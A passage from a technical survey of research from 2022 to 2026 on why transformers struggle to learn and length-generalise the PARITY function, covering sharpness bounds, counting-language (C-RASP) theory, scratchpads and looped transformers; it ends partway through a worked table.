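Layer normalisation has to magnify very small signals to make a transformer sensitive, and random changes to the weights drown out such signals. For example, the last step of the confident version of the hand-built transformer normalises the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0), where s is about 0.0000015 for 1,000 tokens and its sign carries the answer. A slight random change to the constants b₂ of the last feed-forward network would add a random number of around 0.00001 to each entry. The vector would then consist almost entirely of these random numbers, which are the same for every string. Normalisation would magnify them, and the network would give nearly the same output for every input.

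Hahn and Rofin show that something like this happens to every sensitive transformer. They define the sharpness of a network with weights θ as

average of (T with weights θ + Δ, on x, minus T with weights θ, on x)²

where x runs over all strings of length n and Δ over all changes to the weights with a fixed total size ρ. The theorem needs L layers, vectors with d > 12L entries and outputs between −1 and 1. As strings get longer, the sharpness is then at least a/(2n), less a term that shrinks exponentially with d, and this remains true however small ρ is. If the outputs are exactly 1 and −1, the bound is a/n.

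For PARITY, a/n is 1, so on long enough strings an arbitrarily small random change produces an average squared error of nearly 1 or more. A network that has learned nothing and outputs 0 for every string has an error of exactly 1. For functions such as majority, a/n goes to zero and the theorem gives no bound.

The proof follows the example above:

1. A random change Δ shifts the vectors just before each normalisation. For a shifted vector to have a tiny variance, the shift would have to cancel the old vector almost exactly in d − 1 directions at once. This is so improbable that it almost certainly happens at none of the n positions, either for a given string or for any string one flip away from it.
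2. The blowup of the changed network is therefore at most of order n^(3L/d). By the earlier inequality, its sensitivity is at most of order n^(1/2 + 6L/d), apart from a logarithm. If d > 12L, the exponent is below 1.
3. The changed network thus has a much lower average sensitivity than n, and such a function is almost uncorrelated with PARITY. Its correlation with PARITY is at most √(a′/n), where a′ is its own average sensitivity.

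The condition on d is mild. A 32-layer version of the LLaMA language model needs more than 384 entries and has 4,096. The confident version of the hand-built transformer, with three layers and 18 entries, is too narrow, but padding its vectors with unused entries would bring it within the theorem. The changes leave out the positional encodings, because designers often fix these in advance and their number depends on n. The theorem also holds for a family of transformers whose weights vary with n, as long as C stays bounded, so it still applies after multiplying the first layer's scores by log n.

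### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin tested whether the effect appears at ordinary lengths by training two-layer transformers with full attention on PARITY, majority, FIRST and MEAN (the average of the bits, written as 1 and −1). They trained each network on strings of one length, from 4 to 30 bits, using ten random starting points for every function and length. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed.

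| Function | Increase in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

The sharpness of the PARITY networks rose 28 times as fast as that of the majority networks, and at around 30 bits it came close to 1, the theorem's limit for infinitely long strings. In separate experiments with much smaller networks and longer strings, the sharpness for majority also increased, as expected from a sensitivity of order √n. Hahn and Rofin could not train comparable networks on PARITY at those lengths.

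These networks did learn PARITY at a single length. Each saw about ten million strings, which is 1 per cent of all 30-bit strings, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The four-layer causal transformers of He and colleagues, also trained only on final answers, failed even at 8 bits. However, Hahn and Rofin discarded every run with a squared error above 0.001, so their sharpness figures describe only successful runs and do not measure how often training failed.

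In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to zero, as it would if training had to find a steep, narrow minimum. Weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, then shrank the weights, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate. Without weight decay, the sharpness ended up lower, but even after 100,000 steps it was far above the values for the less sensitive functions. With a scratchpad, the sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

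Across many settings of weight decay and learning rate, networks with smaller weights had a larger blowup. For PARITY this trade-off worsened as the strings got longer. At 5 bits it was the same as for the other functions, but at 10, 15 and 20 bits a PARITY network needed larger weights than the others for the same blowup. This pattern agrees with the inequality, although the inequality's constants are such that it only constrains networks on much longer strings.

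Another experiment tested which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin drew random yes-or-no functions on 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings and used them to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the bias was stronger with fewer training strings. New transformers trained on all 1,024 labels ended in flatter minima when they learned the completed function than when they learned the original.

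### How far the argument reaches

The theorem holds the size of the weight change fixed while the string length goes to infinity. At any fixed length, a small enough change does no harm, so a transformer that solves PARITY on 20 bits still solves it after a slight change to its weights. Hahn and Rofin list the lack of bounds for finite lengths as a limitation.

They proved the theorem only for encoders, in which every position attends to the whole string. They left open whether the same limits hold for causal attention, which language models use. The causal transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed on PARITY, but not necessarily for the same reason.

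A more serious gap is that the theorem describes the loss surface but not how the weights move across it during training. Gradient descent tends towards flatter minima, but it can reach sharp ones, as the successful runs at 25 and 30 bits show. The theorem adds to the general obstacle by showing that, for long enough strings, the loss gives no more indication of a nearby PARITY solution than of a distant one.

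The theorem also applies only to confident networks. Its lower bound on sharpness depends on the average sensitivity of the output, which is almost zero when a network's margin shrinks towards zero. For the hand-built transformer without layer normalisation, the average sensitivity of the output at 1,000 tokens is about two billionths, so its loss surface can be arbitrarily flat.

The loss still does little to steer training toward this network, because its cross-entropy is only about a millionth of a bit better than that of a coin toss. Its answers are also not robust. Changing the weight w from 1 to 1.002 reverses nearly all of them, with or without normalisation, and barely changes the loss. A limit on the answers themselves, whatever the margin, required a different proof. In 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved such a limit for a single layer, showing that its average sensitivity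 is at most about √n.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied the whole distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. They require a fixed margin at every length. They prove that with ε > 0, no transformer can keep such a margin on long strings for any function except a constant one, which matches Hahn's lemma. With ε = 0, they prove that a network with randomly drawn weights has, with probability 1, many strings of sensitivity zero once the strings are long enough, meaning strings where no single flip changes the answer. PARITY has no such strings, so the weights that compute it with a fixed margin at all lengths form a set of zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper.

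The prevalence of insensitive functions does not fully explain this bias. A yes-or-no function chosen at random has only about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one string of sensitivity zero. When Kövér and colleagues initialised transformers in four standard ways, the models' sensitivities were heavily skewed towards zero and stayed low after training on PARITY.

But FIRST has no strings of sensitivity zero either, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. By the same proof, the weights that compute it also have zero volume in the limit, yet training learns FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. Zero volume therefore cannot by itself explain why training fails on PARITY. The result also applies only to long strings. For two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, the guaranteed number of insensitive strings is n^26.75, which exceeds the total number of strings until n passes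 200. Average sensitivity, which is 1 for FIRST and n for PARITY, separates the two functions better at the lengths where people train.

Sensitivity does not fully predict what training can learn. Altabaa and colleagues compared its predictions with training results on nine groups of tasks. The predictions were right for six, including PARITY, majority and sparse parities. The other three have low sensitivity, but the transformers did not learn them. One was binary addition, and the other two required the network to look up several positions named in the input and combine the bits found there.

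## Why solutions for short strings fail on longer ones, 2023 to 2026

Sharp minima help explain why transformers rarely fit PARITY, but a network that does fit it on short strings can still fail on longer ones. Many functions agree with PARITY on every string of up to 50 bits, so training on those strings cannot distinguish them. For example, the rule "yes if the number of 1s is odd and at most 49" gives the wrong answer on a string with 51 ones. Since 2023, researchers have tried to predict from the task alone whether a transformer will learn a function that is also correct on longer strings.

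### Short programs in RASP-L

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that a causal transformer trained on short inputs tends to work on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. A RASP program has no loops or branches, and it returns a sequence of the same length as its input. Some operations apply a function to each position separately, as the feed-forward network does. Others imitate an attention head by selecting, for each position, the positions that meet some condition, then averaging their values or counting them.

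In the causal version of RASP, PARITY takes two lines:

c(i) = the number of 1s at positions up to i

p(i) = c(i) mod 2

For the string 10110, the running count c is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the running parity p is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The last value of p is 1, so the string has an odd number of 1s.

RASP accepts any function of a single number, so it allows the second line, but RASP-L does not. Ordinary values in RASP-L must fit into 8 bits, so a table with 256 rows can hold any function of one such value. Positions and counts may grow without limit, but a program may only compare them or move to the next or previous number. It may not do arithmetic on a count or convert it into an ordinary value, so it cannot take a count mod 2. Zhou and colleagues justify the ban by arguing that a network cannot stably compute the parity of arbitrarily large sums, and that a sum learned on short strings will not extend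 to numbers that never occurred in training.

The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits the training strings but fails on longer ones. When counting from one number to another, networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize to longer sequences at all, while those trained on all lengths up to 60 were nearly perfect at 150. For finding the most frequent symbol, training on lengths up to 10 was enough for a median accuracy of 50 per cent at length 60. On parity, accuracy fell to chance on strings only five symbols longer than the training strings.

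The parity result is consistent with the conjecture but hardly tests it. The conjecture is about networks that learn to perform almost perfectly on the training lengths. The parity networks, which had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, did not fit their training set unless they wrote out intermediate steps.

RASP-L is also not fully defined. Zhou and colleagues' program for binary majority compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s, although their rules forbid comparing counts from two separate operations. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether short programs are necessarily easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations, and training may not find the short one.

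### Training as a process of elimination

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem by replacing gradient descent with an idealised procedure. For each length n:

1. Take all causal transformers that can read up to n symbols.
2. Keep those that reproduce the task exactly on every input of length up to n/2.
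3. Among these, choose one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

The question is whether the chosen networks are right on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough.

The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and the rank of the value matrices (how many independent directions a head can pass on). It also contains the sum, over all layers, heads and positions j, of

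(Kp₁ · Qpⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the positional vector of position j. This term penalises heads that connect distant positions merely because of where they are. Short training strings contain no such distant pairs, so training could never correct a harmful connection between them.

The vector size d does not count towards complexity and may grow with n. With fixed precision and a fixed d, a network can distinguish only a limited number of positions, so the procedure produces a series of wider and wider networks instead of one constant-dimension transformer.

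To describe the whole sequence at once, Huang and colleagues define a *limit transformer*. It has a fixed vector size and no maximum input length, and its attention scores include an extra term that depends only on the two positions:

sᵢⱼ = Qyᵢ · Kyⱼ + φ(j, i)

A limit transformer's use of position is *periodic* if its positional vectors repeat after a fixed number of places, as cos iπ does after two. It is *local* if φ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. If both conditions hold, the transformer can determine whether a position is odd or even and can read the previous symbol, but it cannot look up the symbol in the middle of the string.

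The theorem states that two things are equivalent:

- A limit transformer with periodic and local positional information can express the task.
- The complexity of the chosen networks stays bounded, and beyond some length N₀ every chosen network is right on all inputs it can read, including those twice as long as its training inputs.

If complexity is bounded and precision is finite, the chosen networks correspond to only finitely many limit transformers. Any limit transformer that differs from the task makes a mistake on some string, and it drops out permanently once n/2 reaches that string's length. Because there are finitely many, all the wrong ones have dropped out by some length N₀. The hard part is showing that the functions φ cannot reach further and further back as n grows, and the proof uses the penalty on distant connections for this step.

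### Programs that count

To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a counting language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. Every line of a C-RASP program computes either a yes-or-no value or a count for each position i. A program can:

- test which symbol is at position i, and combine yes-or-no values with "and" and "not"
- count the positions up to i at which some yes-or-no value is yes
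- add and subtract counts, or choose between two counts depending on a yes-or-no value
- compare two counts.

An extended version, C-RASP[periodic, local], can also test the remainder when position i is divided by a fixed number and read values a fixed number of positions back.

Majority needs three lines:

C₁(i) = the number of 1s up to i

C₀(i) = the number of 0s up to i

M(i) = yes if C₁(i) ≥ C₀(i)

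At the end of 10110, the program has counted three 1s and two 0s, so it accepts. To recognize (aa)\*, the strings of a's with even length, a program needs a periodic test. It accepts if it has counted no other symbol and the last position is even.

Every C-RASP[periodic, local] program translates into a periodic and local limit transformer. The transformer uses evenly spread attention to store a count c at position i as the fraction c/(i + 1), and compares two counts by the sign of their difference. Majority and (aa)\* have such programs, so by the theorem the idealised procedure generalises to longer strings on both.

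### No counting program for parity

A C-RASP program can compute parity for strings with up to any fixed number of 1s by checking for each odd count separately (exactly one, exactly three, exactly five and so on). The list of cases has to grow with the number of 1s. Huang and colleagues prove that no single C-RASP program computes parity for all strings, even with periodic and local information.

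The two stages of their proof can be combined into one argument. For any program, let s be a common multiple of its periods. A block is a 1 followed by s − 1 zeros, and the program runs on one block, two blocks, three blocks and so on. If s is 4, the first three strings are 1000, 10001000 and 100010001000. A string of m blocks contains m ones, so the correct answer alternates as m increases.

Now follow one fixed place in the block, such as its last symbol, from each block to the next. After enough blocks, every yes-or-no line settles on one value at that place, and every count grows by the same amount per block. This holds for each kind of line in turn:

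- A test for a symbol gives the same result in every block because all blocks are identical.
- A periodic test gives the same result because the block length is a multiple of the period.
- Combinations of settled values are settled.
- A count over all earlier positions grows steadily, because each new block contributes equally once the property it counts has settled.
- A value read from a fixed distance back comes from a fixed place in the same block or an earlier one, which has also settled.
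- Sums and differences of steadily growing counts grow steadily, and so does a choice between two such counts once the deciding value has settled.
- A comparison of two steadily growing counts can still change its result, but not forever. Their difference is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once.

The program has finitely many lines, so beyond some number of blocks its answer stops changing. The right answer keeps alternating, so from then on the program is wrong on every second string. (The printed proof translates the program into one for strings with a single symbol, and its rule for local counts overlooks the case where the program reads from the previous block. The argument above covers that case.)

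Majority does not run into this problem. Adding 1s to a string one at a time changes its parity every time but can change its majority only once, from 0 to 1, and a single comparison can detect that change.

The proof relies on causal counting, so it does not apply to Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer, in which every position has access to the total number of 1s. Huang and colleagues note that PARITY can be expressed in a closely related logic whose quantifiers range over the whole string. Their result therefore does not explain why the DeepMind networks of 2022, which used full attention, failed on longer strings.

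### Testing the predictions on 25 tasks

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks on eight algorithmic tasks, including parity, and on 17 regular languages from the 2020 benchmark of Bhattamishra and colleagues. They trained on inputs of length up to 50 and tested on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. The networks used the standard GPT-2 code, with either a trained vector for each position or no positional encoding.

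Shifting each training string by a random number of places ensured that training adjusted every positional vector. Networks trained this way generalized to longer strings on (aa)\*, unlike the 2020 networks with trainable vectors.

For each algorithmic task, Huang and colleagues tried networks with one, two or four layers. Among the settings that gave perfect accuracy on lengths up to 50, they kept those that did best on lengths 51 to 100. If none was perfect, they used a twelve-layer network. This procedure favours success on longer strings, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

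| Task | Star-free | In AC⁰ | C-RASP program | Extends to longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | not regular | no | yes | yes |
| Binary addition | not regular | yes | no | no |
| (aa)\* | no | yes | yes, with periodic test | yes |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | no | no | no | no |
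| PARITY | no | no | no | no |

The researchers found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. Networks with positional vectors generalized to longer strings on the 13 and failed on the four. Two older classifications, star-free languages and the circuit class AC⁰, match networks' successes and failures less well. Networks fail on one star-free language and succeed on (aa)\*, which is not star-free. They also fail on addition, which is in AC⁰, and succeed on majority, which is outside it.

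Trained only on final answers, a network with positional vectors, four layers, two heads and vectors of 256 numbers fitted parity on strings of up to 50 bits but failed on longer ones. The paper shows the parity accuracies in a plot but does not give the numbers. Without positional vectors, none of the smaller networks fitted the training lengths.

The success at up to 50 bits contrasts with the results of He and colleagues, whose larger networks failed at 8 bits when trained only on final answers. The choice of training strings may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues drew strings so that every possible number of 1s was equally likely. About 6 per cent of their 50-bit strings had at most two 1s, compared with about one in a trillion if each bit is a fair coin toss. Strings with few 1s give the network easy cases to start from, as do short strings, which the DeepMind study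 also used.

### What the idealised procedure assumes

The theorem assumes several conditions that real training does not meet, and some of them make the transformer stronger. The transformer multiplies its attention scores by log n, as Chiang and Cholak did for FIRST. Its feed-forward network may use step functions, so it can tell 500 ones from 499 with full confidence. The theorem also assumes that training finds weights that fit the training lengths perfectly. None of these conditions can be the reason parity falls outside the guarantee.

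Other conditions limit the precision of the transformer's weights, its scores and the exponentials in its softmax. Without a limit on precision, no amount of data could identify the right function. For example, a one-layer transformer can accept a string if α times the number of 1s is at least the number of 0s, for any real number α. The rules for α = 1 and α = 1.001 agree on every string shorter than 2,001 symbols, and rules with closer values of α agree on even longer strings.

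The penalty on distant connections is the least realistic condition, since standard training doesn't include one. Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights have a similar effect. If the vector size grows in proportion to the number of positions, the scores between random positional vectors are so small that the expected penalty stays bounded. Pairs of positions too far apart to occur in training would then keep scores near zero.

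They tested this idea by training only the positional vectors, queries and keys to reproduce given functions of two positions at distances up to 50. They then measured the error at lengths up to 150. Local functions, such as "j is exactly c places before i", extended well with vectors of 256 numbers. Periodic functions extended well with vectors of 32 numbers. Functions that were neither local nor periodic, such as "the distance is a prime number", extended poorly at both sizes.

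Finally, the procedure requires that the effect of position depend only on distance, so that the network runs the same algorithm wherever the string starts in its window. Training does not enforce this either. Huang and colleagues report that trained networks, including GPT-2, often come close to meeting this requirement, and they construct networks that violate it and fail on longer inputs.

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem does not specify how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP in general, or for transformers with two or more layers. C-RASP₊, a fragment that matches fixed-precision transformers, has a computable bound, but it is exponential.

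### Does failing the condition prove failure?

The theory predicts that transformers trained on parity will fail on longer strings, but does not prove it. The main theorem covers training on lengths up to n/2 and testing on lengths up to n. If a task has no periodic and local limit transformer, the theorem implies only that complexity must grow without limit or that some later network must fail. A second theorem proves failure for such tasks, but only for some schedule of training lengths, which may have to grow much more slowly than n/2. A network trained on up to 50 bits could in principle still be right at 100 bits and fail at a far greater length.

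It is also unclear whether these theorems apply to PARITY. The block argument shows that PARITY has no C-RASP program, but the theorems are about limit transformers, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether limit transformers can express more than C-RASP. They do show directly that in a limit transformer, only about log n bits of information about the first half of the input can reach the second half. This rules out copying and addition but not PARITY, which needs only one bit from the first half, its parity.

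*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that a form of fixed-precision transformer expresses exactly what C-RASP can. Because C-RASP cannot express PARITY, no training method could make such a transformer recognise it.

For other transformers, the prediction depends on an assumption about learning. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer can in principle represent tasks outside C-RASP[periodic, local], but needs more parameters or larger weights as the inputs get longer. If training tends to find the simplest solution that fits the training data, it will not learn anything that only longer strings require. For example, a parity program that lists the odd counts of 1s up to 49 is correct on all strings of up to 50 bits, so fitting those strings does not require a case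 for 51.

### Which automata transformers can extend, 2026

Huang and colleagues had to analyze each language separately. Yang and colleagues found a general criterion for which regular languages are in C-RASP without positional information, and an algorithm that checks it. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's *syntactic monoid*, the set of distinct effects that strings can have on the language's smallest automaton.

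The table for PARITY has two entries. A string with an even number of 1s leaves the state unchanged, and a string with an odd number switches it. These two effects form a group, meaning that each can be undone. Yang and colleagues state that C-RASP contains no groups except the trivial one, so PARITY is outside plain C-RASP. The language (aa)\* has the same two-element group and is also outside plain C-RASP, but a periodic test of the position is enough to recognize it, because every symbol switches the state. That test doesn't work for PARITY, where only the 1s switch the state, because the position doesn't determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

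The result also explains why the two small failures in the table of tasks are related. Krohn and Rhodes proved that every finite automaton can be built from two kinds of parts: simple groups, the smallest of which is PARITY's, and flip-flops, which remember the last symbol written. The language "the last symbol other than 2 is a 0" needs a flip-flop. C-RASP can express neither kind. Yang and colleagues replace both with counters over the whole numbers, and characterise C-RASP by the ways such counters can be stacked.

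The criterion separates languages that look almost the same, such as (ab + bbaa)\*, the strings built from ab and bbaa, and (ab + aabb)\*, those built from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of length up to 50 performed very differently on the two when tested on lengths up to 150. Across a broad set of regular languages, membership in C-RASP predicted success on longer strings better than existing classifications did.

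*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends the guarantee to alphabets without a fixed size. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues point out that C-RASP[periodic, local] can also express transformers with the RoPE and ALiBi encodings, so they expect the same failures in those transformers. This agrees with the near-chance parity scores that Ruoss and colleagues reported for both encodings in 2023.

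These negative results all apply to networks that answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Programs for parity exist for networks that can repeat steps, as in the extended language of *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), or write out their steps, as in a C-RASP program by Kraus and colleagues.

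## Computing parity in steps: scratchpads and repeated layers, 2022 to 2026

Parity becomes a different problem if a transformer may write before it answers. Suppose it writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, and can read what it has written. Each new symbol is then the exclusive-or of two earlier ones, which means that it is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ

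For the input 10110, starting from y₀ = 0, the steps are 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The network writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last symbol is the answer. These are the states of the two-state automaton, so the written text serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's hidden state. Each step depends on two symbols, however long the string is.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* defines a task's *globality degree* as the smallest number of input symbols that, together with the total count of each symbol, give usable information about the answer. The parity of the first half of n bits has degree n/2, because any smaller group of those bits is independent of the answer. Writing out the running parities lowers the degree to 2. In the paper's experiments, a causal transformer with six layers and about 10 million weights learned the parity of the first 200 of 400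 bits this way from all ten random starting points. The measure does not class full PARITY as hard, because the counts alone determine the parity of the whole string. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Cabannes and colleagues that two layers are enough to express the step-by-step algorithm.

A scratchpad also removes the sensitivity obstacle. The exclusive-or of two symbols has an average sensitivity of 2 at every length, so Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness falls from about 1 to 2/n for n symbols, or 0.02 for 100 symbols and 0.0002 for 10,000. This fits the low sharpness they measured with a scratchpad.

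The network still has to find the two symbols, and the last parity is easy because it is the most recent symbol. The usual layout puts the string first, then a separator, then the parities, so the bit for the next step is always n places before the most recent symbol. A network trained on strings of up to 20 bits has never had to look back 21 places, as a 21-bit string requires.

### Fine-tuning with written steps, 2022

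In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's LaMDA language models on parity, training on strings of up to about 20 bits and testing on strings of up to 40. Without a scratchpad, models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters all failed on the longer strings in much the same way. When the models wrote out running parities in a scratchpad, they were nearly perfect at the training lengths but still failed on longer strings.

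The researchers suspected three causes: position information that training had never adjusted, a tendency to end the output too early, and distraction by irrelevant symbols. To test the first two, they padded the input and the scratchpad with dummy symbols, so that every example had the same total length and the relevant bit was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still made many mistakes on longer strings, even in the first few steps, which are identical to steps they had been trained on with short strings.

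To test the third cause, Anil and colleagues hid the symbols that a step does not need. On 10110, after the model has written 1, 1, 0, the next step needs only the fourth bit and the last parity, so the model would see the input as x x x 1 x and its own scratchpad as x x 0. With both kinds of irrelevant symbols hidden, the models worked perfectly on longer strings. Irrelevant input bits did more harm than irrelevant scratchpad symbols. Because the model sees only the two symbols it must combine, it does not have to find them. The experiment therefore shows that the models had failed at finding the right symbols, but leaves open how a network could learn to do so.

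Pretrained models did better when they learned the format from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues described parity as a problem about a coin that a series of people flip or leave alone, and showed the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short worked solutions. Without fine-tuning, the model followed the same template for 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning on examples in this format improved accuracy further at both short and long lengths, while fine-tuning without examples in the prompt reduced it at the longest lengths.

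The wording of the prompts may explain part of this success. Each flip had a number and a person's name, as in "(4) Then Williams flips", and the solution repeated both. The model could therefore find the right line by looking for a name, without counting positions. Fine-tuning with examples again failed on longer strings when the prompts used a more artificial style, on which the model had done poorly before fine-tuning.

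The successful model's error rate was roughly constant from step to step, so the chance of at least one mistake grew with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, and 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

### Looking up the right bit, 2024

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, tested directly whether the search was the problem. They distinguish finding a symbol by its content, which attention does well because it compares queries with keys, from finding it by its position in the string, as a program does when it reads the fifth element of an array. Parity requires finding symbols by position.

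They fine-tuned three small pretrained language models on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on up to 60. Each model used a different positional encoding, either ALiBi, RoPE or a trained vector for each position. They changed only the layout of the text. The table gives their results for the ALiBi model, BLOOMZ-560M, with 10110 as the example.

| Layout | Example | Works beyond 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
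| Bits, then parities | 10110, then 11011 | no |
| Each parity directly after its bit | 1 1, 0 1, 1 0, 1 1, 0 1 | yes, perfect up to 60 |
| A random word before each bit, and the same word before its parity | fox 1, sky 0, tea 1 …, then fox 1, sky 1, tea 0 … | yes, perfect up to 60 |
| Random words that do not match | fox 1, sky 0 …, then hat 1, pen 1 … | no |
| The same sign everywhere | # 1, # 0 …, then # 1, # 1 … | no |
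| Ten colour names in a repeating cycle | red 1, green 0 …, then red 1, green 1 … | no |
| The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on | numbered bits, then numbered parities | no |

In the second layout, the two symbols that a step needs are always the last two in the text, whatever the length. In the third, the network searches by content instead of by position. The words must do more than give the network extra room to compute, since the repeated sign fails, and more than make every bit distinguishable, since the non-matching words fail. Colours repeat after ten bits, so in longer inputs a colour no longer identifies a single bit, and the numbers from 21 upwards did not appear as labels in training.

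Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured which symbols influenced each output on a string of 40 bits. With the standard layout, the influence came from the correct bit up to the 20th output, then from scattered symbols. With matching words, it came almost entirely from the correct bit through the last output.

The remedies have limits. In the second layout, an outside program inserts each bit as the model reaches it, so the model receives the string one symbol at a time, much as a recurrent network does. Labeling only every third bit worked nearly as well, but the benefit faded when the labels were more than five bits apart. Models trained with English words as labels did worse when the test used numbers instead. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, for twice as long, the matching words did not help at all. They suggest that the network can still look up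 a word and read the symbol next to it at greater lengths only because it learned this skill from ordinary text.

### A scratchpad that forgets

Networks trained from random weights can also learn to carry out more steps than their training examples contain, if the training hides the older steps. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* proposes an *inductive scratchpad*, a series of states in which each state depends only on the question and the previous state. An attention mask hides all older states, and the position numbers restart for every state, so the network processes the 50th state in the same way as the second.

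For parity, the researchers scattered the bits at random over 60 slots and left the other slots blank. Each state contains a pointer to a slot, the bit in that slot and the running parity. If the bits of 10110 are in slots 2, 5, 6, 9 and 11, the states are:

(2: 1, 1), (5: 0, 1), (6: 1, 0), (9: 1, 1), (11: 0, 1)

To write the next state, the network has to find the first filled slot after the current pointer, copy its bit, and take the exclusive-or of that bit and the last parity. Because of the blanks, training covers all 60 positions even though no training string has more than 30 bits.

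After 2,000 training steps on strings of 1 to 30 bits, the networks worked well on strings of 50 bits, and some of the ten, each trained from a different random starting point, reached 55. The mask removes the distracting scratchpad symbols, as in the experiment by Anil and colleagues, but the network still has to search through the distracting input bits by itself, which may be why accuracy declines before 60 bits.

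### What a one-layer transformer provably learns

These experiments show that written steps help but give no guarantee. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a guarantee for a simplified one-layer transformer. Their task is the parity of m unknown positions in a string of n bits, where m is a power of two. With bits written as 1 and −1, parity is the product of the relevant bits. The network multiplies these bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until only the answer remains. This produces m − 1 values, for example 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 when m = 8.

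The feed-forward part is fixed in advance. It applies a function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the head attends equally to two symbols a and b, it outputs their average, and φ turns the average into their product:

φ((a + b)/2) = ab

For example, 1 and −1 average to 0, which φ maps to −1. Training therefore only has to find which two earlier positions each new value should attend to.

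In the main theorem, the network receives the correct intermediate values during training, both as targets and as input for later steps, a practice called *teacher forcing*. For any constant ε > 0, suppose the network is trained with a single step of gradient descent on at least order n^(2+ε) examples, starting with all attention weights at zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − exp(−n^(ε/2)), its error on new strings is at most of order n^(−ε/8), even when it generates all the intermediate values itself. A bound of order n² means thousands of examples for 64 bits and around a million for 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

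One gradient step suffices because the target correlates much more strongly with the product of the two values that determine it than with the product of any other pair. At the start, all scores are equal, so each new position averages everything before it. The target at that position is the product of two earlier values, so multiplying it by those two values gives 1 on every example. Multiplying it by any other pair gives 1 about as often as −1, so the average over N examples is only of order 1/√N. When N is well above n², the gradient is of order 1/n² for the two correct positions and clearly smaller for all others. A learning rate slightly above order n² then raises the two correct scores far enough to outweigh the rest.

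Without teacher forcing, the network learns from its own intermediate values, which are wrong at first. Kim and Suzuki prove that log₂ m training steps are then enough (five for m = 32), because each step makes one more level of the tree correct. This version needs three additions: each level may read only the levels below it, a filter sets a level's output to zero as long as the previous level's output is uninformative on extra unlabelled strings, and the weights are rounded to whole numbers after every step.

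The theorem applies to a much simplified transformer. The attention scores depend only on position, the layer has no residual connection, and the designer supplies the exclusive-or function and the shape of the tree. The matrix of attention weights has (n + m − 1)² entries, so each length needs a larger network. The theorem shows that intermediate targets make the hidden positions easy to find at a given length. It does not cover longer strings, where finding the right position is the main difficulty.

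Kim and Suzuki also trained the network at ordinary learning rates, on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with 8, 16 or 32 relevant positions. With 32 positions, the network learned the task with either teacher forcing or the filter. With intermediate targets alone, the loss on the early steps fell, but the final answer never became better than a guess.

### Applying the same layer again

A transformer can also repeat its computation without writing anything. A *looped transformer* feeds the output of a layer, or a block of layers, back into the same layer, so that the number of weights stays fixed while the number of rounds grows with the input. As a simple example, let each position hold a value v that starts at 0, and let every round replace it by the exclusive-or of the position's own bit and the left neighbour's value (0 for the first position). On 10110 this gives:

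| After round | Values at positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 0 |
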